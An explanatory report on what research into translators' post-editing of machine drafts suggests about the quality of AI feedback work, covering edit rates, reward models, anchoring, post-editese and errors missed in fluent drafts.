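# What translators' experience of correcting machine drafts predicts for the quality and welfare of AI feedback workers

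## What post-editors and AI feedback workers do

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation to a required standard instead of translating from scratch. Professional translators do it for manuals, websites, legal texts and, more recently, subtitles, and clients usually pay less per word for it than for unaided translation. AI feedback work is a newer occupation in which people compare, score, edit or write the outputs of AI models, and developers use the results to train or evaluate those models. In both jobs, a person reads machine-written text and decides what, if anything, is wrong with it. Researchers have studied post-editors for much longer than they have studied feedback workers, so translators' experience may help predict how feedback work will turn out. How well it does so depends partly on how similar the tasks in the two jobs are.

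### One sentence from source to delivery

A German appliance manual might contain this line: "Den Filter erst nach dem Abkühlen des Geräts entnehmen und nie in der Spülmaschine oder mit heißem Wasser reinigen." A translation system might return this draft: "Remove the filter after the device has cooled and never clean it in the dishwasher or with warm water."

The draft reads well, but it has two errors of meaning. The German *erst* means that the filter may come out *only* after the appliance has cooled, and *heißem* means hot, not warm. If the client's word list has "appliance", the draft's "device" is also a terminology error. The post-editor compares the draft with the source and changes it to "Remove the filter only after the appliance has cooled and never clean it in the dishwasher or with hot water."

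*A short guide to post-editing* (Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra, 2021) describes the steps around that correction. The post-editor first judges whether the draft needs changing and, if so, repairs it or translates the sentence from scratch. Once the post-editor confirms the sentence, the software adds it to a translation memory, a database that suggests wording from earlier translations of similar sentences. The translation company checks the finished text and delivers it to the client. The post-editor should also be able to report the system's weaknesses so that its developers can improve it.

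The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) set rules for post-editing in its standard 18587, which it has since marked for revision. The standard describes post-editing as involving three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version. It distinguishes full post-editing, which aims at a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only at a text that readers can understand.

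Under the guidelines for both levels, the editor keeps as much of the machine's wording as possible and repairs wrong meaning, omissions and offensive content. Full post-editing also requires correct grammar and the client's terminology. A light post-editor would therefore restore "only" and "hot" in the filter sentence and leave "device" unchanged. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra think this restraint is the hardest part of light post-editing for most professionals, who are used to fixing everything. They also concede that real projects seldom fit neatly into two levels.

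Revision is a different job, in which a second person checks a finished translation against its source. Like post-editors, revisers of human translations work on text they didn't write, but the errors differ. Human translators make typing mistakes, which machines hardly ever do, and machines make syntax or word-choice mistakes that a trained translator almost never would. A reviser can also ask the translator about an odd phrase.

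Some newer tools blur these distinctions. An interactive system changes its suggestion while the translator types, and an adaptive system learns from each correction. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on post-editing, Nunes Vieira, Alonso and Bywood (2019) argue for counting work with all these tools as post-editing, although some vendors avoid the word because translators dislike it. A translator who uses an adaptive system is already supplying training data as a by-product of ordinary work.

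### How the drafts changed

The machine's part of the work has changed more than the editor's. The earliest systems were rule-based, combining dictionaries with hand-written grammar rules. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated one by translating about sixty carefully chosen Russian sentences. People who corrected such output had low status. Nunes Vieira and colleagues quote a 1951 paper that called the post-editor the machine's "human partner", and early planners did not always expect post-editors to know the source language.

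Statistical systems calculated the most probable translation from large collections of existing translations instead of following rules. Google put such a system online in 2006, then moved to neural translation in 2016. A neural system learns an internal representation of sentences from its training data and produces the translation word by word. For editors, the change in the kind of errors mattered as much as the change in quality. A statistical system repeated its mistakes, so an editor could learn where to look. Neural drafts are more fluent, which, as Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra point out, makes the remaining errors harder to spot.

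Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write drafts as well. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the field's annual competition that covers 23 translation directions. A language model writes a series of candidate translations, with a prompt to refine them. Language models then compare the candidates two at a time in a round robin, and the winner becomes the submission. Machines therefore do a version of the feedback worker's comparison task before anyone reads the draft.

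Much of what researchers know about post-editing comes from studies of older machine translation systems. Drafts from today's systems may save editors more time than those studies found, and the errors in them may be harder to find.

### Counting the edits

The usual measure of how much an editor changed is the edit rate, which is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected text. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) allows four kinds of edit: inserting a word, deleting a word, substituting one word for another, and shifting a run of words to a new place. Each counts as one edit, no matter how far a shift moves the words.

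The corrected filter sentence has 20 words, not counting punctuation. The post-editor inserted "only" and changed "device" to "appliance" and "warm" to "hot". Three edits over 20 words give an edit rate of 3/20 = 0.15. The light version, which keeps "device", has a rate of 2/20 = 0.10.

The measured edit rate depends heavily on the comparison text. In an example from Snover and colleagues, a draft about a Saudi denial differs from an independent human translation by one shift, two substitutions and one insertion. That is 4 edits over 13 words, or 31%, though the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. Snover and colleagues instead had a person edit the draft, with as few changes as possible, until it was fluent and had the right meaning, and then counted the edits between the draft and that version. On 100 Arabic sentences translated into English by two systems, the average rate fell from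 49.6% against independent translations to 33.5% against the edited drafts. Other annotators then checked the edited versions without seeing the machine output and changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small slips.

The edit rate measures only how many words the editor changed. Restoring the word "only" might prevent a burn, while swapping "device" for "appliance" pleases a client, but each edit adds 0.05 to the rate. If the editor hesitates over a sentence for a minute and then leaves it unchanged, it scores zero.

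### The feedback worker's tasks

A feedback worker usually starts with a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and one or more answers from a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, current to 2026, describes choosing between two answers as the most common format. The worker marks a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which allows a tie only if it has an odd number of points. The resulting preference label is relative, so when both answers are wrong, the worker still picks the less bad one.

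In scoring tasks, workers rate a single answer with a number, often from 1 to 5. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an early dataset of this type, about 200 annotators in the United States scored answers on several attributes. They worked from written criteria for every rating level, and their training ended with a test on 35 sample answers. At least two people then reviewed each annotation.

In error-marking tasks, workers flag the faulty words in an answer, or label each step of a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. On some projects, they write a critique instead. Workers also edit answers or write them from scratch, and answers written from scratch supplied much of the data for the first stage of training early chatbots. Workers can also grade an answer against a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as "names the correct dosage" or "stays under 200 words".

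Lambert explains that developers rely more on workers' judgments than on their writing because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The translation industry made much the same assumption when it moved from translating to post-editing.

### From preference labels to a reward model

A single preference label covers one pair of answers. To make it useful for answers that nobody has rated, developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The standard version, as Lambert sets it out, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparison. Each answer has a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is pA/(pA + pB). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A, gives:

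P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(-1.5)), or about 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result because only the difference matters.

Training compares this prediction with the worker's choice and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if the worker chose A and about 1.70 if the worker chose B. Training then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over all the labels. Under this formula, B, the less expected choice, pushes the two scores about four and a half times as hard as A. A developer wants this larger push if the worker noticed something the scores didn't reflect, but not if the worker clicked the wrong button.

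The label also records little of the judgment behind it. Lambert notes that even where workers mark eight degrees of preference, developers have often reduced the answer to "A" or "B" before training. Developers then use the trained reward model to score new answers and steer another model towards the high-scoring ones, so a worker's habits of judgment can affect text that the worker never sees.

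### Where editing enters AI training

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes annotators who both chose and edited answers. At each turn of a conversation with the models, they compared two answers from different models and recorded whether the one they preferred was significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then edit that answer themselves or tell the model how to revise it. Some of the data therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

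Meta trained only on pairs where the annotator had marked one of the two stronger levels of preference. It discarded the near-ties, which are presumably the pairs annotators thought about longest. Human judgments were also a small share of the training data, most of which came from models. For instance, Meta's reward model selected the best answer to a prompt from typically 10 to 30 candidates.

NVIDIA made editing a separate job when it built the *HelpSteer3* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people wrote a short criticism of each answer, starting with a verdict on how helpful it was. The project sent the three criticisms that agreed most to a separate pool of annotators, who edited the answer accordingly. The main training set had 14,461 original answers with edits. For languages other than English, NVIDIA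 recruited through Translated, a translation company, so the labour markets for translation and AI feedback already overlap.

Post-editors will recognize several details of this work. Early on, many editors ignored the criticisms and changed what they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues classed these as bad edits and had the tasks redone. Bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 33, probably, they suggest, because deleting text is easier than writing it. The rule against personal taste has a different purpose from the post-editor's rule to keep the machine's wording, but both require a skilled writer to hold back.

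HelpSteer3 editors start with an answer that other people have already found faulty, and with a description of the faults. NVIDIA removed answers that most annotators had found either perfect or useless, reasoning that no one could meaningfully improve the perfect ones and that the useless ones needed complete rewriting. Post-editors, by contrast, get the whole text, including perfect and useless sentences, and have to work out which are which.

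Restrained editing also affected training, because a model learns from edit pairs (a draft and its corrected version) both what to change and how much to leave alone. A model trained on the HelpSteer3 pairs returned a substantial share of answers unchanged. Wang and colleagues suspect that it copied as a shortcut, since human editors had kept most of the original words. They then trained the model to prefer good edits over both bad edits and unchanged copies.

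### What machines now judge, and what people still do

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, at least outside the leading laboratories, and that many new teams skip human data altogether. Cost is one reason. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks.

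No human label is needed when software can check an answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or testing whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Language models increasingly judge answers to other tasks. *EvoRS* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards as a way for model judges to supervise open-ended work at scale.

In *Writer-R1* (2026), a project on creative and other open-ended writing, a model scores each item in a rubric, and the reward is the total score divided by the maximum possible total. An answer that scores 4, 2 and 3 out of 5 on three items gets 9/15 = 0.6, and so does one that scores 2, 3 and 4. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object that the usual sum of points loses this information, and they use a statistical model of the whole pattern of verdicts instead.

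The criteria are often still human work. An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each, which experts had curated. A language model then did all the grading during training, for about $12 in total. The experiment and the model were both small, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Lambert's contract, but it shows that grading has become cheap. Expert criteria are still expensive, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost of writing them by hand prohibitive at scale. It also finds that machine-written rubrics tend to reward generic qualities such as clarity while neglecting the points that need subject knowledge.

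People therefore keep the harder tasks. Apart from preference labels, Lambert says human data today is mainly used for prompts, which determine what topics a model trains on, and for tasks at the edge of what models can do. Models can most easily take over routine comparison, the task that most resembles quick post-editing.

The table pairs each feedback task with the translation task in which a person does the most similar work on the text. It doesn't show whether findings about one group of workers hold for the other.

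| Feedback task | Closest translation task | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | Choosing between a translation memory match and a machine draft | The translator goes on to edit the choice; the feedback worker often stops there |
| Scoring an answer | Rating a machine translation for fluency and accuracy | The translation rater can check against a source or reference text; the feedback worker may have to look up facts |
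| Marking errors | Marking the faulty stretches of a machine translation | Errors in an answer may lie in its reasoning or its facts |
| Editing an answer | Full post-editing | A post-editor finds the errors alone; HelpSteer3 editors received other people's criticisms |
| Writing an answer | Unaided translation | The translator has a source text that fixes the content |
| Grading against a rubric | Checking a translation against the client's specifications | The check decides whether a text is ready for delivery; the grade can become a training reward |

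## How a machine draft shapes the finished text

Post-editors and feedback workers who edit answers both start from a machine's draft. Their edited text may be correct but still differ from what they would have written on their own. This difference is mostly a matter of style for a translation client, but for an AI developer it also affects what a model learns, because the edited text becomes training data.

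### Anchoring, priming and automation bias

A translator working without a machine draft might translate the German filter instruction as "Let the appliance cool down before you take out the filter." When correcting the machine draft, the same translator might deliver "Remove the filter only after the appliance has cooled." Both are correct, but the second keeps the machine draft's verb and clause order.

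That difference is anchoring, the effect of a first suggestion on a later judgment, compared with the judgment the person would have made without it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. *Translation and Anchoring Bias* (Litwin, 2025) applies the idea to translators, who may consider a narrower range of solutions after seeing a first wording. One likely cause is priming, in which reading certain words or structures makes a person more likely to use them. Another is that an editor who sees an acceptable solution has little reason to look for a different one.

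Automation bias, which is narrower than anchoring, means accepting a machine's wrong output, or failing to check it, because a machine produced it. A colleague's draft can also anchor a translator. Editors often keep a draft's wording without any bias, because it is good or because they are following guidelines to keep as much of it as possible.

The finished text can look the same in all these cases, so researchers compare it with versions that similar people write unaided. If the edited versions are closer to the draft than the unaided ones are, the draft influenced the editors. Judges who don't know how each version was produced are best placed to decide whether that influence did any harm.

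Litwin's data show why the unaided group matters. Over four years, 94 Polish students translated an English tourist text about Rhodes containing the odd phrase "one can determine the ruins". In 66 translations, the ruins remained something a visitor sees, as in the English, instead of becoming the subject of the sentence. Litwin counts these as anchored. But every student had read the English phrase, and following the source is part of a translator's job, so nobody can tell how many would have chosen that structure anyway.

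Light editing alone is poor evidence of automation bias, which an experimenter can isolate by hiding where a draft came from. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of scientific writing, authors edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They still made substantially fewer edits to the AI-written ones, mainly because of properties of the text, such as readability, and not because of their beliefs about AI.

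### Faster and better, but closer to the draft

For *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 16 professional freelance translators for each of three target languages (Arabic, French and German) and paid them about $52 each to translate 27 English sentences. The sentences came from Wikipedia paragraphs on the flag of Japan, the 1896 Olympics, schizophrenia and the infinite monkey theorem. Each translator translated a randomly chosen set of the sentences unaided and the rest from a Google Translate draft of March 2012. The draft appeared in the text box, where the translator could edit or delete it.

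Crowd workers then compared the sixteen translations of each sentence two at a time, with the source and a reference translation in view. Green and colleagues collected three judgments on each of the 120 pairs. In all three languages, post-editing was faster than unaided translation and the crowd workers ranked its results higher, though the ranking margin was least convincing in German.

To measure priming, the researchers took the edit distance between the machine draft and every finished translation. This is a count of edits like the one in the edit rate, except that only neighbours can change places. The unaided translators had never seen the draft, so their distance from it shows how far a translation would differ from it anyway. The effect of the draft is what remains after subtraction:

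pull of the draft = distance of unaided translations − distance of post-edited translations

The priming effect was positive and highly statistically significant in each language. Green and colleagues report the test results but not the distances, so their experiment establishes that the drafts primed the translators, but not how strongly.

In one of their French examples, Google had translated "loss of train of thought" with the word for a railway train. The translator replaced it with *fil* ("thread"), the proper idiom, and corrected the grammar of the subject and verb. The rest of the clause stayed as Google had written it.

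The edited sentences ranked higher, so much of what the translators kept from the machine drafts was evidently worth keeping. But the crowd workers who ranked them saw only one sentence at a time, so they could miss habits that are harmless in one sentence and noticeable only over a longer text, such as always choosing the most common word.

### Post-editese

Researchers look for such habits by counting them. They call the measurable traits that set post-edited texts apart from unaided translations "post-editese". A common measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The old man and the old dog" has seven words, five of them different, so its ratio is 5/7, or about 0.71. "The old man and his ageing dog" has seven words, all different, so its ratio is 1. Longer texts have lower ratios because common words repeat, so ratios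 can be fairly compared only between translations of the same source.

Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, measured lexical variety in three existing collections of translated news and subtitles, covering five translation directions. Compared with unaided translations, post-edited texts had between 1.2% and 4.8% less variety, and raw machine output had between 2.9% and 10.9% less. The post-edited version fell between the other two in every case. In the English–German subtitles, for example, the machine output was 10.9% below the unaided translation and the post-edited text was 3.9% below it, so the editors had restored about two thirds of the missing variety.

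Toral's explanation is that translation systems tend to produce the solutions that were most frequent in their training data. Editors add some variety, but the draft has already primed them with the frequent choice. In the subtitles, neural drafts were better than statistical ones by the usual measure, since they needed less correction, but both the neural drafts and the texts people edited from them had less variety.

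The collections were not built for this purpose, and two of them have flaws. Volunteers, not necessarily professionals, produced the unaided subtitles. In one of the news collections, the unaided translators worked from a Czech original while the machine worked from a translation of it. Most of the editors were also told to do light post-editing, so some of the similarity may come from following those instructions. The remaining collection, of Chinese news translated into English, used professionals for both the unaided translation and the editing, and the editors did full post-editing. It showed the largest gap, 4.8%, so the effect is hard to attribute to these flaws.

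Other researchers have looked for post-editese and not found it. Toral reports that Daems and colleagues (2017) showed translation students news articles in Dutch, and the students couldn't reliably pick out the post-edited ones. A computer classifier using 55 features of vocabulary, grammar and meaning also found no dependable difference. These results can be right even if post-editese exists. In the English–German subtitles the ratio fell from 0.20 to about 0.19, a difference that can be measured over hundreds of sentences but that a reader of one article would probably never notice. Readers also don't necessarily mind post-edited text. In a Canadian study of short library texts that Toral also describes, 49% of Spanish-speaking immigrants preferred one of the post-edited versions and 42% preferred the unaided translation.

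### What literary translators lose

The drawback of working from a machine draft is easier to see in fiction, where a translator often has to invent something. *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) reports an experiment in which a science-fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut was translated into Catalan and Dutch. For each language, two professional literary translators each translated half of the story unaided and post-edited a machine draft of the other half. The drafts came from neural systems trained on novels.

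Before the translation began, two researchers marked 185 places in the English, such as metaphors, puns and slang, where a routine translation would not do. Professional literary translators then reviewed the results without knowing how anyone had produced them. At each marked place they recorded whether the translation reproduced the English image or departed from it in a way that worked, which the researchers call a creative shift. They also gave points for errors, from 1 for a minor one to 15 for a critical one, and "kudos" for exceptionally good solutions. The score combines all of this:

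creativity = (creative shifts / marked places − (error points − kudos) / words in the source) × 100

For the unaided Catalan text, the score is (82/185 − (31 − 5)/2,548) × 100, or 43. The post-edited Catalan text scored 33 and the raw machine output −8. In Dutch the scores were 41, 25 and −7.

The formula combines creative shifts and errors, which anchoring could affect differently. In Catalan, having fewer creative shifts accounted for about nine of the ten points that post-editing lost. In Dutch, it again accounted for about nine points, but extra errors accounted for nearly seven more, so most of the difference between the two languages came from errors.

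The same experiment measured the pull that Green and colleagues detected. In Catalan, the average edit rate between the machine output and the finished text was 62% for unaided translation and 55% for post-editing, a difference of 7 points. In Dutch, the rates were 59% and 42%, a difference of 17 points. The Dutch translators thought less of their drafts than the Catalan translators did, yet changed them less. Both were new to post-editing, and Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suggest that they may have felt obliged to preserve the draft.

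In interviews, the translators described being "primed or conditioned" by the draft, and one compared it to a corset. They were less good at judging the finished text. One thought a reader would find the post-edited and unaided halves identical, but reviewers were surprised to learn that the same people had done both. With only four translators, the exact scores mean little, but the difference was in the same direction for both languages.

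Working from a machine draft may make less experienced translators less creative, but it can also keep them from misreading the source. Guerberof-Arenas, Valdez and Dorst (2024), in *Does training in post-editing affect creativity?*, had eleven students translate and post-edit literary texts on the first and last days of a technology course. The students were more creative when translating unaided but made significantly fewer errors when post-editing.

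### Drafts from language models

Large language models translate idioms less literally than earlier systems, so their drafts might constrain an editor less. *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four professional translators and part of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, translated from English into Italian. Post-edited GPT-4 drafts scored 26.5% for creativity, about the same as unaided translation at 25.5%. Edited drafts from a small Mistral model scored 24.9% and those from GPT-3.5 scored 20.1%. Where a model had failed to render one of Atwood's invented words, the translators had to come up with their own translation, which left them freer than a passable draft would have.

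A later experiment, reported in *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026), points the other way. Professional literary translators worked on extracts of about 150 words from poems, short stories and thrillers, either unaided or by correcting drafts that GPT-4o produced when prompted to translate creatively. They translated from English into Dutch and Catalan and from Russian into Dutch. The unaided translations scored significantly higher for creativity and contained significantly fewer errors than the post-edited ones.

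A post-editor can change the wording of a machine draft and still keep its image. In one example, the English reads "Sally had emerged from her book". The machine translation into Catalan had Sally "had come out", which the post-editor changed to "had emerged". The unaided translator wrote that Sally had lifted her head. An edit rate would count the post-editor's new verb as a change, although both versions describe Sally coming out of her book.

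The two teams used different formulas for their final scores. Castaldo and colleagues measured translation quality with an automatic metric, while Gerrits and colleagues had professionals identify the errors. Only the share of marked places with a creative shift can be compared directly.

| Study | Target language | Source of the draft | Creative shifts, unaided | Creative shifts, post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
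| Guerberof-Arenas and Toral | Catalan | Neural system trained on novels | 44% | 35% |
| Guerberof-Arenas and Toral | Dutch | Neural system trained on novels | 43% | 34% |
| Castaldo and colleagues | Italian | GPT-4 | 30% | 32% |
| Castaldo and colleagues | Italian | Mistral 7B | 30% | 30% |
| Castaldo and colleagues | Italian | GPT-3.5 | 30% | 24% |
| Gerrits and colleagues | Dutch and Catalan | GPT-4o | 55% | 35% |

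The disagreement is therefore about the shifts themselves as well as the formulas. The difference in shifts that Gerrits and colleagues found was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.11), but their test ignored that the versions came in matched sets. The unaided version had more creative shifts in all nine sets, which makes an effect of the draft likely, at least for literary texts in these languages. The Italian result is a reason to doubt that the effect is universal. Each of these experiments depended on only four translators, and models have improved since.

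Editors' ability to restore what a draft lacks also seems to depend on how bad the draft is. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, returned to the Atwood translations and compared the emotional force of their vocabulary with that of the unaided version. Among the most emotional sentences, editing raised the number that kept their intensity from five to eight for GPT-3.5 and from six to seven for GPT-4, but lowered it from six to four for Mistral, the weakest system. These counts are too small to settle whether draft quality made the difference, but the researchers suggest that translators working on the weak draft had to focus on accuracy and fluency first.

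### People who edit AI prose

A feedback worker who edits an English answer has no foreign source text to follow, so is freer to depart from the draft. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested how far people use that freedom. Its 81 participants chose writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They did some tasks alone, writing from their own notes. For others, a language model turned their notes into a draft, which they edited until it sounded like them.

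The researchers measured style with a model that places texts by the same author close together. They report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Editing moved the texts towards the participants' own unaided style (*g* = 0.55) and away from the AI's (0.41), but the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to the participants' own (1.43). Each person's edited texts were also closer to other people's edited texts than to that person's unaided writing (1.14). Part of these gaps may come from subject matter, because each person's edited and unaided texts were for different tasks.

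Participants still judged their edited texts as representative of their personal style as the ones they had written alone. The literary translator who expected readers to see no difference had made a similar mistake. If editors can't notice a draft's influence, asking them about it won't reveal it.

Paid professionals improve AI prose. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits, between seven and eight per paragraph, and sorted them by the kind of fault they corrected, using seven categories that included clichés and unnecessary exposition. Expert judges generally preferred the writers' versions to versions edited by a language model, and preferred the model-edited versions to the unedited paragraphs.

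In one paragraph, the model described a narrator and father who visit a Japanese restaurant every other Thursday, where the chef greets them with a nod. The editor kept the Thursday routine and the nod, but added a specific detail that the draft lacked, which was that they had been coming for two years, since the narrator's mother died. The preference test compared edited paragraphs only with other versions of the same draft, so it measures how much the editing helped, not what the writers would have produced from a blank page.

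Beginners show both effects too. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), people new to audio description (the spoken account of a film's images for blind viewers) finished in less than half the time when they had good AI drafts. They changed the drafts substantially but could still miss subtle inaccuracies or stick to the draft's wording.

### What anchoring does to an edit pair

Developers can use an edit pair (a model's draft and a person's corrected version of it) as training data in two ways. They can treat it as a comparison in which the edited version is preferred, or they can train a model to imitate the edited version. Anchoring affects these two uses differently.

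Take the comparison first, and suppose that a very simple reward model scores an answer by counting its clichés and its factual errors:

score = a × (number of clichés) + b × (number of errors)

Training has to find the weights *a* for each cliché and *b* for each error, both of which should turn out negative. The draft has three clichés and one error. The editor corrects the error but, anchored by the draft, leaves the clichés. The edited version's score minus the draft's is then (3a + 0b) − (3a + 1b) = −b. As the previous section explained, the predicted preference depends only on this difference, which doesn't contain *a*. Training on this pair therefore lowers *b*, as it should, but doesn't change *a*.

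If the editor had removed two of the three clichés, the difference would have been −2a − b, and the reward model would have learned from this partial correction that fewer clichés are better. A real reward model is a neural network without a separate weight for each fault, so the cancellation is less exact, but the model still learns little from a flaw that is the same in both versions.

Imitation is more sensitive to what the editor misses, because it raises the probability of every word in the edited text, including those the editor should have changed. A model learns to write three clichés if it imitates the fully anchored version, and one if it imitates the half-finished correction. Similarly, a model that imitates post-edited translations with a reduced vocabulary would learn that reduced vocabulary.

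There is still a good argument for keeping edits close to the draft. Two independently written answers may differ in length, order, tone and facts, and a preference label doesn't record which difference decided the choice. If the preferred answer is also longer, the reward model may learn to favour length. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute some of the florid, over-explained prose of language models to this kind of bias in preference labels. They also point out that choosing between two equally flawed answers does nothing to improve a model. Almost every difference between a draft and its edited version is a change the editor chose to make, so the training signal comes from those changes.

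In 2013, Green and colleagues found that post-edited sentences differed from both unaided translations and the raw machine output, and they proposed using the corrections to improve the system. Developers now also produce such data without people. For *North Small Translate* (2026), a translation model from Cohere, one system wrote drafts and a stronger language model post-edited them. The developers trained their model on these examples to repair drafts. In some examples, the faulty passages were already marked.

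The closeness that makes an edit pair precise also hides whatever the editor overlooked, and combining such pairs with other answers can lead training to reward those flaws. Meta's three-answer rankings, for instance, also placed the edited answer above a rejected one from another model. Suppose the edited answer still has its three clichés and the rejected one has none. The difference in scores now includes +3a, and training on that comparison raises *a*, which rewards clichés. This can happen even if nobody likes clichés, as long as the editor leaves them in an answer that is better for other reasons.

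A developer could check for this by having some workers answer the same prompts unaided and comparing their answers with the edited ones, as the translation researchers did. Adding the unaided answers to the training comparisons would also give the reward model examples without patterns carried over from a draft. But unaided answers cost more to produce and bring back the problem of answers that differ in many ways at once, so they work better as a supplement to edit pairs than as a replacement.

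## Errors that editors leave in fluent drafts

Editors who keep a draft's wording sometimes keep its mistakes too. A missed error, one that an editor leaves uncorrected or a rater leaves unreported, usually does more harm than a clause order copied from the draft, because the client or AI developer receives a wrong text that a person has approved.

### Why an editor leaves an error

An editor might confirm the draft of the filter instruction without comparing it with the German, or compare the two and still miss the error in "warm water". Another might notice that "warm" is too weak for *heißem* but decide that it is close enough. An editor whose German is shaky may not know that *erst* requires the missing "only". These four causes of error need different remedies. More time may help an editor who skips the comparison, but it won't teach an editor what *erst* means.

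The finished sentence can be identical in all four cases, but the amount of editing around an error gives some indication of the cause. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, had 28 students of English in Japan correct a Google translation of a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. Google mistranslated one sentence, in which Gil Amelio of Apple "turned to NeXT Computer", as saying that he went to work there. The students changed less in this sentence than in the average one, yet it accounted for 38% of all the errors in their finished texts, so most of them had evidently not noticed the problem.

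Another sentence credits Jobs as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but in the draft he "became a member". The students edited this sentence more than average, and some wrote that Jobs had invested money. They could tell the draft was wrong but didn't know what "credited" meant.

Editors can also lack knowledge of the subject. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) compared 16 specialists in natural language processing with a mixed group of four translators and linguists. Both groups corrected French machine translations of research abstracts from the specialists' field, and the specialists produced better versions. But the researchers had encouraged the specialists to edit abstracts of their own papers, so the specialists already knew what the English was supposed to mean.

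### Separating skipped sentences from accepted errors

Picinini and Ueffing (2017), in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, tried to isolate the errors that an editor had looked at and accepted. They used 713 segments (mostly single sentences) of eBay product descriptions, totaling 14,986 words. Microsoft's statistical system had translated them from English into Portuguese, and one post-editor had corrected the drafts. Another language expert then corrected the post-editor's version, and the researchers checked whether each mistake corrected at this stage came from the machine.

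The researchers first had to exclude text that the post-editor had barely worked on. A single unchanged segment may have been correct in the draft, but a long run of them is suspicious. So they calculated a form of edit rate for each segment and averaged it over the most recent 30. If an editor whose rate is normally 0.25 skips ten segments in a row, the rolling average falls to (20 × 0.25 + 10 × 0)/30, or about 0.17, and the chart dips. The eBay editor's chart dipped around segments 221 and 441, and when the researchers read those passages, they found incomplete editing in the second.

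Excluding such passages, they counted 270 machine errors that the editor had left, or 18 per 1,000 words. From experience, they consider a translation high quality if it has at most 2 errors of any kind per 1,000 words. Many of the 270 involved words with several meanings. For example, the machine translated "bar" as a place that serves drinks in a phrase about legal materials "of benefit to the bar", and it turned neck pain into throat pain.

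Picinini and Ueffing treat these errors as conscious decisions to accept the draft, but their method can't establish that. It separates cases where the editor changed the draft and got it wrong, which suggests a lack of knowledge, but an editor who lacks knowledge may also change nothing. A rolling average also can't show whether an editor skipped an occasional difficult sentence. The figure of 18 per 1,000 is best read as an upper limit on what this editor knowingly accepted, and it describes one person working with an old type of system.

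The researchers also retested the sentences behind 22 of the errors, all involving ambiguous modifiers such as "lectern, choir and boundary mics", on Microsoft's newer neural system. It got 10 of them right. Better systems leave fewer errors for editors to miss, so the final texts should improve, provided that editors still catch about the same share of the errors that remain.

### A literal draft and an idiomatic one

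That share can fall when a draft reads better. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5 translate a 594-word British newspaper editorial about the European Union into French twice. One prompt only asked for a translation. The other also asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural French and no phrases copied from English. Two experienced translators marked the errors in both drafts and agreed on 31 in the more literal one and 24 in the more idiomatic one.

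Twelve master's students, all native French speakers, then had 110 minutes to bring a draft up to full quality. Six, chosen at random, got the literal draft and the other six got the idiomatic one. None knew where their draft came from. The students with the literal draft left 49.2% of its errors untouched and successfully corrected about 31%. Those with the idiomatic draft left 70.8% untouched and successfully corrected about 15%.

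One English sentence describes a war that has "horrified European populations". The literal draft kept this phrase, but the idiomatic draft said the war had shocked *les opinions publiques*, public opinion in general. Three of the six students didn't restore "European". The French read naturally, so only a comparison with the English would have revealed the omission.

The percentages are shares of different totals. On average, students left about 15 of 31 errors (49.2%) untouched in one draft and 17 of 24 (70.8%) in the other, so slightly more errors remained in the draft that began with fewer. The finished texts also had other problems. The table averages the two annotators' counts for each student's text.

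| Average per finished text | Literal draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft errors left untouched | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Draft errors corrected only partly or wrongly | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| New errors introduced by the student | 5.5 | 3.3 |
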